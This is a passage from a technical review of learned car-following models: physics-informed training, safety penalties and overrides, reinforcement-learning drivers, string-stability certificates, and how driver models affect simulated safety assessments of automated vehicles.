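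The allowance is slightly larger than the usual error, so the total stays near zero in normal operation. If the errors stay slightly above the allowance for several seconds, the total climbs until it crosses a threshold. The method can therefore detect a persistent error that is too small to notice at any single moment. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that the usual error changes with the traffic, for example between a city centre and the road to an airport, so a single allowance may not be enough.

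This kind of monitoring needs the true outcome, which a vehicle on the road can observe a second after its prediction but a traffic simulator lacks because it has no real driver. An analyst can still use it before the simulation starts, by checking one-step predictions against a recording from the new road. It is also the only one of these warnings that could detect an automated leader. If people respond differently to an automated leader at the same speed, gap and approach rate, the state still resembles the training data, so neither the ensemble's disagreement nor the distance from that data will increase.

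A simple car-following model is easier to check during a simulation than the trajectory predictors in these studies. Its state consists of only three numbers, so the analyst can look up each state in the map of the training data and see how many drivers were ever there. How well this works for car-following still needs testing, but recording the share of each run spent in nearly empty parts of the map takes little effort. If a network spends 20% of a simulated rush hour there, a low gap error on its test vehicles gives little reason to trust the simulation.

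## Adding physical rules and safety limits to a learned model

More recordings of near misses would probably make learned models safer, but nobody can safely stage enough of them. Researchers have so far tried adding knowledge about driving to the training, or limiting the trained network's outputs.

These additions offer very different degrees of assurance. A soft penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows when the network breaks a rule or limit. Because training also minimises the error on the data, the trained network may still break the rule where doing so improves the fit. A tested property held in every case that someone checked on the finished model. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has simulated. Some researchers confuse these levels and describe a penalty as a guarantee.

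### Training a network to agree with the IDM

Mo, Shi and Di (2020), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models*, trained networks on recorded states together with extra states of their own choosing. A recorded state comes with the driver's acceleration. For the extra ones, called collocation states, they picked a speed, gap and approach rate and computed the acceleration with a formula such as the IDM. The loss combines both errors, each averaged over its own states:

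loss = α × (network − driver)² + (1 − α) × (network − IDM)²

With α = 1 this is ordinary one-step training, and a lower α gives the IDM's acceleration more weight. In the earlier example, the follower drives at 20 m/s, 30 m behind an equally fast leader, and the IDM brakes at 0.25 m/s². If the recorded drivers hold their speed there and the state counts equally in both averages, the loss is smallest when the network returns α × 0 + (1 − α) × (−0.25), which is −0.075 m/s² for α = 0.7. In states with no recordings nearby, the IDM's acceleration is the only target, so the network learns to copy it.

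Mo and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data from an IDM with added noise. On average, the physics term cut the squared acceleration error by 16.8% in emergency braking and by 1.3% in cruising. They explain that a network can learn cruising without the physics term, since the acceleration is always zero, but sudden braking is hard to learn from few examples.

This was close to a best case, because the physics term used the same IDM and parameters that had generated the data. The "emergency" braking was also mild, capped at 2 m/s², which is about the IDM's comfortable deceleration.

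The way α was chosen also favoured the method. Mo and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 and chose the value with the lowest error on the test data. Since α = 1 is the plain network, the best of the four can hardly do worse than it, and random differences between training runs could produce a gain of 1.3% even if the physics did not help. The 16.8% gain is harder to explain this way. Choosing α on a separate validation set would have avoided the problem.

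On NGSIM data, the physics-informed networks again had lower errors than both the plain network and the IDM. The gain shrank as the number of training states grew. Across 50 repeats of the comparison with different random samples, the median error was still lower with the physics term.

The training sets held only 5 to 100 recorded states, and 100 states correspond to ten seconds of driving at 10 Hz. The network had about 330,000 weights. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 review, credits the method with substantially outperforming pure networks, particularly when data are sparse. That is fair for training sets this small, but someone using all of NGSIM would have millions of rows.

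Mo and colleagues also shuffled individual states before splitting them into training, validation and test sets, so the same drivers appear in all three. Such a split usually gives most test rows a near-identical neighbour in the training set. This is less of a problem here, because fewer than one test row in 200 would have an immediate neighbour there if the 100 training states were drawn at random from all 45,000. The choice of drivers is a bigger limitation. The 45,000 states came from the 50 car-following episodes with the most similar fitted parameters, so the test provides little evidence about drivers with other habits.

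In a second version, the IDM's parameters are trained along with the network. They appear only in the second term of the loss, so training fits the IDM to the network's output and never directly to the recordings. On artificial data with 400 training states, this version recovered all five parameters to within about 9%. On NGSIM it gave a lower test error than an IDM calibrated beforehand, but the fitted parameter values were unusual, with a maximum acceleration a between 0.21 and 0.43 m/s² and a time gap T of 0.5 to 0.74 s.

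One-step fitting typically gives low values of the maximum acceleration a, and Mo and colleagues lowered a further by pairing each state with the acceleration one second later. They call the fitted parameters realistic, but with the other values from the largest training set, slow traffic would be string stable only if a were above 6.6 m/s², and the fitted value is 0.43 m/s². Although this may not reduce the network's accuracy, it makes the parameters unsuitable for use in a traffic simulator.

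An LSTM needed more data than a feedforward network to benefit. With one second of history, the physics-informed LSTM beat its feedforward counterpart only when it had more than ten training states, and with three seconds of history it did worse.

#### Choosing the formula and the extra states

Adding a physical formula to a network helps only if the formula is accurate enough. *Understanding Physics and AI Synergy in Car-following Models* (Zhong, Kontar and colleagues, 2024) combined four versions of Newell's model with four kinds of network. The best hybrid used the formula that was most accurate on its own and the network that was most accurate on its own, an LSTM with an attention mechanism. Hybrids based on the two weaker formulas did worse than the networks alone. The most elaborate formula, designed for automated vehicles, helped less than a simpler one made for human drivers in stop-and-go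 traffic. The study used 16 NGSIM trajectories, four of them for testing, so the exact ranking could easily change, but it makes sense that pulling a network toward an inaccurate formula would make its predictions worse.

Mo and colleagues picked their extra states at random. It would make more sense for an analyst with plenty of recordings to choose states that the training data doesn't cover, such as short gaps that are closing fast, because the IDM's predictions are most useful there. The analyst would first have to cap the IDM's braking at about 8 m/s², because otherwise a single state with a tiny gap would outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in a squared error.

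Even then, the IDM's proven minimum gap doesn't apply to the network. The proof depends on braking that grows without limit as the gap closes, and a network trained to imitate the IDM at a few hundred points isn't guaranteed to brake that way between or beyond those points. For example, the physics-informed networks in the three-road test described earlier still collided.

### Penalising responses with the wrong sign

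A penalty can also act on the response itself, without any formula for the network to imitate. Li, Halatsis and Stern (2023), in *RACER*, trained an LSTM to imitate cars with adaptive cruise control. During training, automatic differentiation gives the derivatives of the acceleration, and the loss adds up those with the wrong sign:

loss = (network − car)² + λ₁ max(0, f_v) + λ₂ max(0, −f_s) + λ₃ max(0, f_Δv)

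For instance, the penalty applies to a network that brakes less when the gap shrinks, because its f_s is negative. The penalty is zero for any network that responds correctly, however it drives otherwise. The network can therefore fit the data much more freely than it could under a penalty for deviating from the IDM.

The table shows the gap RMSE in rollouts, in metres, for one car at two cruise control settings. OVRV is the simple formula mentioned earlier, based on the gap and the speed difference.

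| Cruise control setting | OVRV | Plain LSTM | Physics-informed LSTM | LSTM with sign penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest gap | 1.47 | 0.305 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| Longest gap | 22.76 | Collided | 2.57 | 0.394 |

At the longest-gap setting, the plain LSTM matched the recorded accelerations well in one-step prediction but crashed in the rollout. OVRV's error of almost 23 m is due more to the fitting than to the formula, since Li and colleagues calibrated the model on one-step acceleration.

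On the test data at the shortest-gap setting, the plain LSTM responded to the gap with the wrong sign about 60% of the time. The physics-informed LSTM had the wrong sign about half the time for both gap and speed, while the LSTM with penalties never had the wrong sign.

Li and colleagues use a soft penalty, which discourages safety violations but doesn't prevent them, yet they describe the result as "hard safety bounds" and list its safety guarantee as complete. The zero violations they report are a test result. Their dataset had a little over 6,000 rows, about ten minutes of driving, and a tenth of it was for testing. A few hundred rows in which consecutive states are nearly identical can't rule out violations in other situations.

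The penalty also seems to cover only part of the network's response. The network takes the current speed, gap and relative speed as one input and the recent history, which also contains gaps and speeds, as another. Li and colleagues penalise derivatives only with respect to the current state. If the car ahead has been too close for a second, the network could still react wrongly to that history without penalty.

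A model with the correct signs can still cause a collision. The OVRV formula fitted to the shortest-gap setting has the right sign in every possible state. But when travelling at 25 m/s with a stopped car 40 m ahead, it starts by braking at 5.6 m/s² when 7.8 m/s² is needed, and it hits the car at about 14 m/s.

#### Penalising string instability

KIDL, the method in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*, takes its driving knowledge from a language model instead of recordings. The researchers drew 10,000 combinations of speed, gap and relative speed and asked the language model DeepSeek V2.5 five times for a suitable acceleration in each. They then trained a small network to predict the most frequent answer. For one combination, four answers were 1 m/s² and the fifth was −5 m/s² because the language model had miscalculated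 the time to collision, so choosing the most frequent answer removed the error.

The loss for the small network is:

loss = (network − language model)² + 5000 × sign penalty + 0.9 × stability penalty

KIDL's sign penalty works like the one in *RACER*, but leaves out the response to speed. For the stability penalty, training finds the network's steady states and evaluates the left side of the earlier string stability condition at each one. The penalty depends on how far the lowest value falls below zero, and is zero if every steady state meets the condition.

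The penalties made the small network a less accurate copy of its teacher, the language model. Its accelerations differed from the language model's by 20.6% without penalties, 29.7% with the sign penalty and 33.7% with both. But the penalties brought it closer to real drivers. On 25 recordings from I-80, each 15 s long, its gap error fell from 4.16 m without penalties to 3.76 m with the sign penalty and 3.78 m with both. The language model's error was 4.06 m. Apparently some of the language model's output was inconsistent, and the sign penalty kept the small network from copying part of that inconsistency.

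With the sign penalty alone, the network was still string unstable. Correct signs make a single follower settle down, but string stability also depends on the relative strengths of its responses.

The researchers then varied the weight of the stability penalty. As the weight increased, the error on recorded trajectories fell and then rose. It was lowest at a weight of 0.6, but some steady states were still unstable there. The researchers chose 0.9, where all the tested steady states were stable. The error at this weight was above the minimum but still lower than without a stability penalty.

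The language model's driver may have amplified waves more than people do, so that some damping made it more realistic and further damping made it less so. If so, an analyst who wants to simulate human traffic would stop at a weight of 0.6, while a designer of cruise control would go on to 0.9.

The shape of the penalty explains why 0.6 wasn't enough. Training reduces the shortfall only while doing so lowers the penalty by more than it raises the prediction error, so below a certain weight some instability remains. Above that weight the shortfall disappears, but the penalty then drops to zero and stops pushing the network further into the stable range. A network trained this way may end up with hardly any of the stability margin required in noisy traffic.

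The evidence for KIDL's stability is better than a low loss. After training, the researchers evaluated the stability condition at all the steady states they had found and confirmed the result in the 100-car simulation described earlier. These tests don't guarantee stability, and the result applies to small disturbances. The network also passed the test for local stability, but the researchers' claim that the sign penalty inherently ensures this goes too far, because they set the weight for the speed response to zero and a penalty alone can't ensure stability.

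### Overriding the network with a safe speed

The simulator can check each acceleration the network outputs before applying it to the car, without changing how the network learns. If that acceleration would leave the car unable to stop in time, the simulator uses a formula to brake the car instead.

The classic check comes from the idea behind Gipps's model. Suppose the leader, driving at v_l, suddenly brakes at b until it stops. The follower, driving at v, keeps its speed for a reaction time τ and then also brakes at b. It stops at least s₀ behind the leader if

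vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ s − s₀ + v_l²/(2b)

The left side is the distance the follower needs and the right side is the distance it has. Solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v_safe = −bτ + √(b²τ² + v_l² + 2b(s − s₀))

With b = 4 m/s², τ = 1 s, v_l = 15 m/s and s − s₀ = 20 m, this is −4 + √(16 + 225 + 160), or 16.0 m/s. As a check, a follower at that speed covers 16 m while reacting and 32 m while braking. The leader needs 28 m to stop and starts 20 m further ahead, so the distances match.

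If the leader can brake harder than the follower, v_l² must be multiplied by the ratio of the follower's braking to the leader's. The table shows how the safe speed changes for the same gap and leader speed.

| Follower's braking (m/s²) | Leader's braking (m/s²) | Reaction time (s) | Safe speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 17.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 13.2 |
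| 4 | 8 | 1 | 13.0 |

Doubling the braking of both cars hardly matters, but a longer reaction time or a leader with better brakes makes a large difference.

This method can support a proof. As long as the follower is at or below its safe speed, it has a way to avoid the leader whatever the leader does within the assumed limits. The override rejects any acceleration that would take this way out from the follower, so a collision can't happen. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights at all, and would hold for a network that always demanded full throttle. It does depend on several assumptions:

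- the leader never brakes harder than the formula allows for, and doesn't stop dead by hitting something;
- the follower can really brake at b, on a wet road as well;
- it reacts within τ, including any delay from the simulator's time step;
- it knows the gap and the leader's speed exactly;
- it starts at or below the safe speed, and no car cuts in at a shorter distance than the rule permits.

If one of them fails, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the leader in the example brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4, and s₀ is 2 m. A follower that reacts after 1 s and brakes at 4 m/s² then hits it at almost 10 m/s.

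#### Gipps-LSTM

*A Safety Control Method of Car-Following Trajectory Planning Based on LSTM* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes an override of this kind for an LSTM trained on NGSIM. At every time step, the program simulates the leader braking steadily to a stop while the LSTM drives the follower. If the simulation ends without a collision, the follower uses the LSTM's acceleration. Otherwise, it brakes just hard enough to stop behind the point where the leader would come to rest.

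The plain LSTM collided in 108 of 1,029 NGSIM trajectories and in 75 of 625 trajectories from a drone video of another road. With the override, it collided in none of them. If the 1,654 runs were independent, zero collisions would put the collision rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

The rule is weaker than the safe-speed formula above because it leaves out the reaction time and assumes that the leader brakes at 3.21 m/s² on NGSIM or 3.61 m/s² on the other road. Chen, Bai and colleagues found these values by calibrating the model to recordings of ordinary traffic. In an emergency stop, the leader can brake more than twice as hard.

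The braking formula also compares only the cars' stopping positions, so it can miss a collision that happens before they stop. Take a follower at 20 m/s, 10 m behind a leader at 10 m/s that brakes at exactly the assumed 3.21 m/s². The leader stops after 15.6 m, so the follower has 25.6 m in which to stop, and the formula gives a deceleration of 7.8 m/s². At that deceleration, the cars touch after about 1.6 s, with the follower still moving 2.8 m/s faster than the leader. The safe-speed formula avoids this problem by assuming equal braking for both cars.

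The rule worked better in their tests than these weaknesses suggest. The combined model had no collisions when leaders braked at 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s², although three of these values exceed what the rule allows for on NGSIM. The model recalculates ten times a second, so it brakes harder as soon as the leader turns out to be slower than expected. The evidence that Gipps-LSTM avoids collisions therefore comes from tests, because the proof applies only to a stricter version that they didn't build.

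#### What an override costs

In a line of ten cars, replacing all nine LSTM followers with the combined model lowered the average speed by 0.8% and shortened the time the line took to settle from 75 to 50 s. The average time to collision, counting only moments when it was below 10 s, rose from 2.9 to 4.1 s, which Chen, Bai and colleagues report as a 42% improvement in safety. They acknowledge that switching between the LSTM and the rule can cause sudden changes in acceleration and make the ride less comfortable.

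A more serious problem for a model of human drivers is that people often drive faster than a cautious formula allows. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart. With a minimum gap s₀ of 2 m, braking b of 4 m/s² and a reaction time τ of 1 s, the safe speed is 18.8 m/s, so the override would slow the follower even though many real drivers would consider its driving normal. With braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 1 s, as in Laughter's analysis of expressway traffic, an override would interfere in roughly one in seven moments of real driving. The simulated traffic would then have longer gaps than the traffic it represents, and probably a lower capacity.

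Less cautious values make the override interfere less. With b = 8 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the safe speed in the same example is 21.0 m/s, and the network keeps control. The guarantee then covers only followers that react and brake that well, a condition that can be set in a simulator. With any values, it helps to record how often the override is active and to compare the gap error with and without it. If it is active 0.1% of the time, the network still produces almost entirely its own traffic, but at 15%, the behavior in dense traffic, where the override matters most, comes mostly from the formula.

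A follower with an override that works can also never crash, so it can't be used to estimate how often people do.

### Training a driver with rewards

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded follower. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, let a small network drive behind an artificial leader whose speed varied randomly between 0 and 16.6 m/s. Every 0.1 s the follower received a reward made up of three parts:

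- **Safety:** a penalty of up to 1 when avoiding a collision requires braking harder than a comfortable 2 m/s².
- **Gap:** up to 0.5 for keeping a gap close to 2 m plus the distance covered in the desired time gap T.
- **Comfort:** a small penalty that grows with the square of the jerk.

A second network, trained separately, sets the acceleration on an empty road, and the car uses the lower of the two networks' accelerations. Training adjusts a network to maximize total reward, with the reward at each step weighted 5% less than at the step before. A reward two seconds ahead therefore has 36% of its full weight, and one five seconds ahead has 8%. The car-following network reached its best average reward after about 8,900 runs of 50 s, or more than 120 hours of simulated driving.

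The trained follower reacted to small speed differences even in ordinary driving, when the safety term, the only part of the reward that depends on speed difference, is zero. It presumably learned to do this because early corrections helped it avoid unsafe situations later.

The network trained with rewards never crashed in the tests. When a leader braked at 9 m/s² to a full stop, the network's car stopped behind it, braking at no more than about 5 m/s². Behind 15 leaders recorded in Naples, its shortest time to collision was 1.99 s, compared with 2.04 s for an IDM with matching parameters. On this measure, training with rewards produced a network about as safe as the IDM.

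All of this has been tested but not proved. The safety reward is a soft penalty like those above, because a large enough gain in the other reward terms could in principle outweigh it. Hart and colleagues also assume the car carries out every acceleration instantly and leave response delays to later work.

They call the model unconditionally string stable, based on results from only five followers. The variation in acceleration decreased from car to car behind both the artificial leader and a real one. As explained earlier, though, a line this short can look stable when it isn't. A run with 100 followers, or the derivative test, would be more convincing.

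#### Is it still a model of people?

Hart and colleagues chose not to imitate human drivers, whose behaviour they consider suboptimal. Their first three followers accelerated and braked less than the three people who had driven behind the same leader in Naples. They count this as a success, which it is for a cruise control system, but it would be an error in a simulation of human traffic.

The model is still connected to human driving through its reward, which uses parameters much like the IDM's, including the desired speed, the time gap T and the comfortable deceleration. Hart and colleagues calibrated the IDM to one Naples driver, put the resulting parameters into the reward, and trained the network on artificial leaders as before. The network's squared error in the logarithm of the gap was 389, 7% lower than the IDM's 418, even though the IDM had been fitted to that driver's trajectory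 and the network had never seen it. The result comes from one recording of one driver, so it is only a hint that people roughly pursue the goals in the reward.

The reward doesn't account for how people fall short of those goals. A driver who looks at the radio for two seconds isn't maximising anything related to the gap. Such lapses help create the waves in real traffic, and a follower trained to be smooth and attentive will remove those waves. One could add delays, perception errors and persistent random deviations after training, and compare the resulting gaps and waves with recordings. Without that step, I would treat the trained follower as a design for an automated vehicle.

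Changing the reward may not solve the problem either. FollowNet's reinforcement-learning model was rewarded for matching recorded gaps, but its accelerations were far too jerky for a human driver.

### Proving string stability for a learned controller

Some researchers want rigorous guarantees for automated vehicles as well as tests. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) criticises earlier work on learned controllers for relying either on simulations or on linearisation, which describes small disturbances and can be wrong for large ones. The paper found no earlier research that rigorously guaranteed string stability for a neural network controller.

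The proposed solution is a certificate. This is a second function, V, which is zero in steady driving and grows with the distance from it. In simplified form, the certificate is valid if every vehicle i satisfies

next V_i ≤ c × V_i + d × V_(i−1), with c + d < 1

in every state within a stated range, where vehicle i − 1 is the one in front. The constant c describes how quickly a vehicle's own disturbance dies out, and d how much it takes over from its leader. With c = 0.9 and d = 0.05, if the leader's V never exceeds 10, the follower's V eventually settles at or below 0.05 × 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The bound halves from each car to the next. Since the inequality involves only two neighbours, the result holds for a line of any length.

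Researchers can train a neural network to serve as V instead of finding it by hand, then use a verification program to check the inequality. The program calculates bounds on the outputs for whole blocks of states, such as all gaps from 20 to 21 m combined with all speeds from 10 to 11 m/s, rather than sampling individual states. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the inequality holds in a block, the program divides that block further. If every block passes, the inequality is proved for the entire range.

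*Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Control for Interconnected Systems*, a closely related paper, also improves the controller by putting states that violate the inequality back into the training, repeating this until the program finds no more. In a simulated line of automated and other vehicles, the method formally guaranteed string stability for a controller trained by reinforcement learning while preserving its original performance. *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon* (2024) applies a similar approach to platoons of different vehicles, using a learned function to certify that the platoon returns to steady driving.

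After training, KIDL's stability condition was evaluated at a finite number of steady states, for small disturbances. A verified certificate covers every state in its range, including large disturbances and states far from steady driving. However, the computing time for verification generally rises steeply with the size of the network and the number of inputs. An LSTM with a second of history has thirty inputs instead of three, so verifying one should be much harder than verifying a small feedforward controller.

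A certificate also applies only to the equations used to prove it. In a line that includes human drivers, some of those equations describe people, and the proof doesn't cover drivers who respond differently. String stability doesn't rule out collisions unless the certificate also guarantees that the gap stays above zero, because a disturbance can shrink from the second follower to the hundredth after the first has hit its leader.

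## Using a driver model to judge the safety of automated vehicles

Serious crashes are so rare that an automated vehicle would have to drive an enormous distance on real roads to show that it has fewer of them than people do. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that a 2022 EU regulation sets its target as an accident rate per hour, and that proving any system meets such a target is difficult. Developers and regulators therefore do much of the testing in simulation, where driver models control the traffic around the vehicle under test. A driver model can also take that vehicle's place, to show whether a good human driver would have avoided the crash.

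### How an error in the driver model affects the verdict

Suppose an automated vehicle travelling at 25 m/s mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². A person is driving 30 m behind at the same speed and can brake equally hard. If this driver reacts after 1 s, their car covers 25 m before braking and stops 5 m short of the automated vehicle. If the driver was looking at a phone and reacts after 2 s, their car covers 50 m before braking and hits the automated vehicle.

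An IDM follower starts braking at once and always stops in time. So if one version of the software makes this mistake every 1,000 km and another every 100,000 km, a simulation with IDM followers shows no rear-end collisions for either, even though the first version would endanger people a hundred times as often on a real road.

Learned followers can cause the opposite error. FollowNet's LSTM has a collision rate of 2.8%. If it followed an automated vehicle in 1,000 similar runs, the assessor could expect about 28 rear-end collisions even if the vehicle drove perfectly. This number would typically vary by about five by chance, so a software fault that added three collisions would go unnoticed.

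*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a driver model from earlier research on 3,279 motorway lane changes. The researchers trained the model on each lane change and then tested it in the same situation. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the others.

One remedy is to count only the collisions that are the tested vehicle's fault. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Planners Meet Reality* that the nuPlan benchmark does this, giving a run zero points if the vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road. This method removes many false alarms, but if the follower always counts as at fault in a rear-end collision, it also excludes collisions that the tested vehicle caused by braking for something harmless, such as a shadow.

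### Why a crash-free model can't measure risk

In their review of the IDM, Zhou and colleagues argue that the model's freedom from collisions makes it suitable for driver assistance but not for evaluating driving safety. They say the same of every safe car-following model. A measure of risk has to rise when driving becomes more dangerous, but a collision rate that is zero by construction stays at zero on a wet road, at short gaps and behind a vehicle that brakes for no reason.

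An assessor could count near misses instead, since an IDM follower can still have a short time to collision. But how short that time gets depends on the comfortable deceleration b, which is often hard to estimate accurately from ordinary recordings, so the count would depend partly on a guessed value of b.

The argument applies only to the risk from other drivers' mistakes. IDM traffic can still expose gross errors in the automated vehicle's own driving, such as running into the back of an IDM car.

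The IDM produces collisions when its braking is limited and a reaction delay is added, but the collision rate then depends on the delay the analyst chose. Estimating real risk requires a model that reproduces drivers' mistakes about as often as people make them.

### Drivers who misjudge and react late

Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of such models in *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?* They started with five formulas from the IDM family and added human limits in every possible combination, which gave 800 models. The simulated drivers could perceive the traffic late or misjudge speed, gap and approach rate. They could compensate by extrapolating from what they had last seen, watching three vehicles ahead instead of one, or varying their desired gap.

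In some versions, the delay and the misjudgments grow when driving becomes too demanding. The model calculates the demand from the time gap h:

task load = e^(−h/h₀) / C

Here h₀ sets how quickly the demand falls as the time gap grows, and C is the driver's capacity. Above a critical load, the driver's awareness declines. With h₀ = 2 s and C = 0.5, the load is 1.21 at a time gap of 1 s and 1.56 at 0.5 s. If the critical load is 1, awareness is lost completely at a load of 2, and the reaction delay rises from 0.5 s to 1.5 s as awareness falls, then the delay is 0.71 s at the 1 s gap and 1.06 s at the 0.5 s gap. A driver who drifts too close therefore reacts more slowly when there is least time to react. The formula leaves out phones and other distractions unrelated to the car ahead.

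The researchers fitted every model separately to each of 109 recordings from the United States, Germany and Japan. They then ran two collision tests. In the first, the leader braked at 9 m/s² to a stop and the followers had parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. This test shows whether a model can crash at all. In the second, the leaders came from the recordings and the followers' parameters came from the fitted values, with the correlations between them preserved. The two tests took 17.9 billion simulations. The researchers compared the results with rear-end collision rates from 2017 to 2021 on the largest Italian motorway network.

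#### Better fits, far too many crashes

Adding all four types of human feature (delay, misjudgment, attention to several leaders and a variable desired gap) to the best of the five formulas cut its fitting error by 81%, measured as the shortfall from the best model on the same recording. The gap error itself fell by less. The two most promising versions had 17 and 22 extra parameters, fitted to recordings averaging 40 s on highD and 50 s on NGSIM. These recordings were too short to set aside part of each for testing, so some of the improvement may come from overfitting.

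In the second collision test, most of the fitted models had at least 100,000 rear-end collisions per 100 million km, or at least one every 1,000 km. Punzo and colleagues say this is about 10,000 times the Italian rate, which would be roughly one collision every 10 million km. Models that varied only the desired gap, with no delay or misjudgment, had no collisions in this test, although some could crash in the first test.

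Even one collision every 1,000 km is a low rate for a learned model. At an average speed of 60 km/h, FollowNet's LSTM would have collided about once every 9 km.

The comparison with Italy is a little biased against the simulated drivers because they always had a leader, while real motorway driving includes stretches of empty road. Crash statistics also tend to omit minor collisions. Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation*, cite an estimate that 70 to 75% of rear-end crashes damage only property. If the Italian figures left out all of these and half the kilometres had no leader, the true rate would be about eight times higher, but the models would still crash more than a thousand times too often.

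One cause is the rule for watching several vehicles, which raised the collision rate about tenfold even though it improved the fit to ordinary driving. The rule replaces the driver's own gap with a weighted average of that gap and the gaps farther ahead. For example, with gaps of 10 m, 30 m and 40 m and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a driver who is 10 m behind the leader behaves as if the gap were 22 m.

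Ordinary driving also reveals little about how badly a driver misjudges gaps. In the IDM, the actual gap s appears only in the ratio s*/s, where s* is the desired gap. A driver who sees every gap as 30% longer than it is and wants a time gap of 1.95 s can therefore drive exactly like one who sees correctly and wants 1.5 s, if the other parts of s* are scaled to match. Fitting the model to recorded gaps can't distinguish these drivers, so it may assign a large perception error to a driver who has none.

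The parameters that most affected accuracy were also the most strongly linked to collisions, especially the constant errors in perceived speed and gap. Punzo and colleagues conclude that improving collision rates would reduce accuracy in ordinary driving. They recommend searching for the set of compromises in which neither measure can improve without worsening the other.

Their preferred model also reproduced the measured road capacity and the speed of traffic waves fairly well. An assessor who saw only those results would have had no reason to question its collision rate.

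#### Starting from real crashes

Bärgman and colleagues avoid the problem of the overall rate by starting from reconstructions of 103 real rear-end crashes in Germany. They simulated how each crash could have unfolded with other drivers in the following car. The simulated drivers crash because they look away from the road, follow too closely, brake less hard than the car can, or are too sleepy to react. The durations of their off-road glances come from recordings of real drivers.

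The German database includes only crashes with an injury, while the simulation also produces light bumps. The researchers therefore adjusted the simulated crashes to the same mix of severities before comparing the two. After this adjustment, they judged the model a reasonably good generator of crashes. When they removed the longest glances, as a system that warns inattentive drivers might, many crashes disappeared and the rest were milder on average.

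This method can estimate what share of crashes a safety system would prevent, but not how many crashes occur per kilometre, because every simulation begins with a situation that led to a crash.

### The traffic in today's test platforms

Most simulators still use much simpler driver models. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically rely on simple rules or replay recorded vehicles. In *REARL*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also class AIMSUN and highway-env as rule-based, and criticise these tools for modelling collisions too imprecisely. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) compare the benchmarks for automated driving.

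| Platform or benchmark | Traffic around the tested vehicle |
|---|---|
| SUMO, VISSIM, AIMSUN, highway-env | Car-following and lane-changing rules |
| CARLA, Waymax | Rule-based, typically the IDM |
| NAVSIM, Bench2Drive | Doesn't react to the tested vehicle |
| nuPlan | Replayed recordings or the IDM |
| nuPlan with SMART (Hagedorn and colleagues) | Learned |
| nuPlan-R | Learned for the most relevant vehicles, replayed for the rest |

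In nuPlan, the IDM reacts only to the vehicle ahead in its own lane. If the tested vehicle signals a lane change, an IDM car in the next lane does not respond until the vehicle has moved over, and then brakes too hard. SMART, the learned alternative, is a transformer that predicts each vehicle's next short movement from the map and the vehicles' recent movements.

#### Scoring the traffic itself

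Researchers need to check that a learned traffic model is realistic before using it to test automated vehicles. Waymo's Sim Agents challenge, in which SMART did well, combines measures of motion, interaction and adherence to the map into a single realism score. Simulated traffic scores well if it behaves like real traffic overall, even if individual vehicles do not repeat their recorded paths.

Peng and colleagues compared the distribution of times to collision in simulation with that in the recordings, using a measure that is zero if the two distributions are identical. They also counted collisions in 8 s simulations, with the same learned planner driving the tested vehicle each time.

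| Traffic | Difference in times to collision (× 0.01) | Collisions among other vehicles | Collisions with the tested vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | – | 0.40% | 1.53% |
| IDM | 6.15 | 0.17% | 2.33% |
| nuPlan-R's learned traffic | 1.49 | 0.44% | 1.45% |

Times to collision were much closer to real ones in the learned traffic than in the IDM traffic. The IDM cars seldom hit each other but were involved in more collisions with the tested vehicle. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the IDM cars' late reactions in complex situations.

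The replayed recording has a collision rate of 0.40%, but those vehicles almost certainly did not crash in reality, so most of these "collisions" are probably measurement errors that make neighbouring vehicles overlap. The learned traffic's 0.44% is about as good as this test can show, but it does not measure real risk. At the Italian motorway rate, a car driving at 60 km/h for 8 s would have about a one in 75 million chance of a rear-end collision.

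Learned traffic may also become less realistic the longer a simulation runs. *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training only on recorded states, and retrains the vehicles nearest to the tested one in simulations where every vehicle reacts at each step. REARL instead compares speeds and spacings with real motorway data during the run, and a language model corrects the vehicles when they deviate too far. REARL improved on an earlier method but reports an average time headway of 22.9, presumably in seconds, which is about ten times a normal following headway.

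#### Different traffic, different winner

Peng and colleagues then tested the same driving systems in both kinds of traffic on difficult nuPlan scenarios. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort.

| Driver of the tested vehicle | Score in IDM traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner, a learned planner | 68.83 | 75.70 |
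| Replay of the human driver | 68.80 | 85.85 |

An assessor using IDM traffic would prefer PDM-Closed, and one using learned traffic would prefer Diffusion Planner. The choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain the change. The test scenarios were chosen because PDM-Closed had scored worst in them, so switching traffic models should, if anything, have raised its score.

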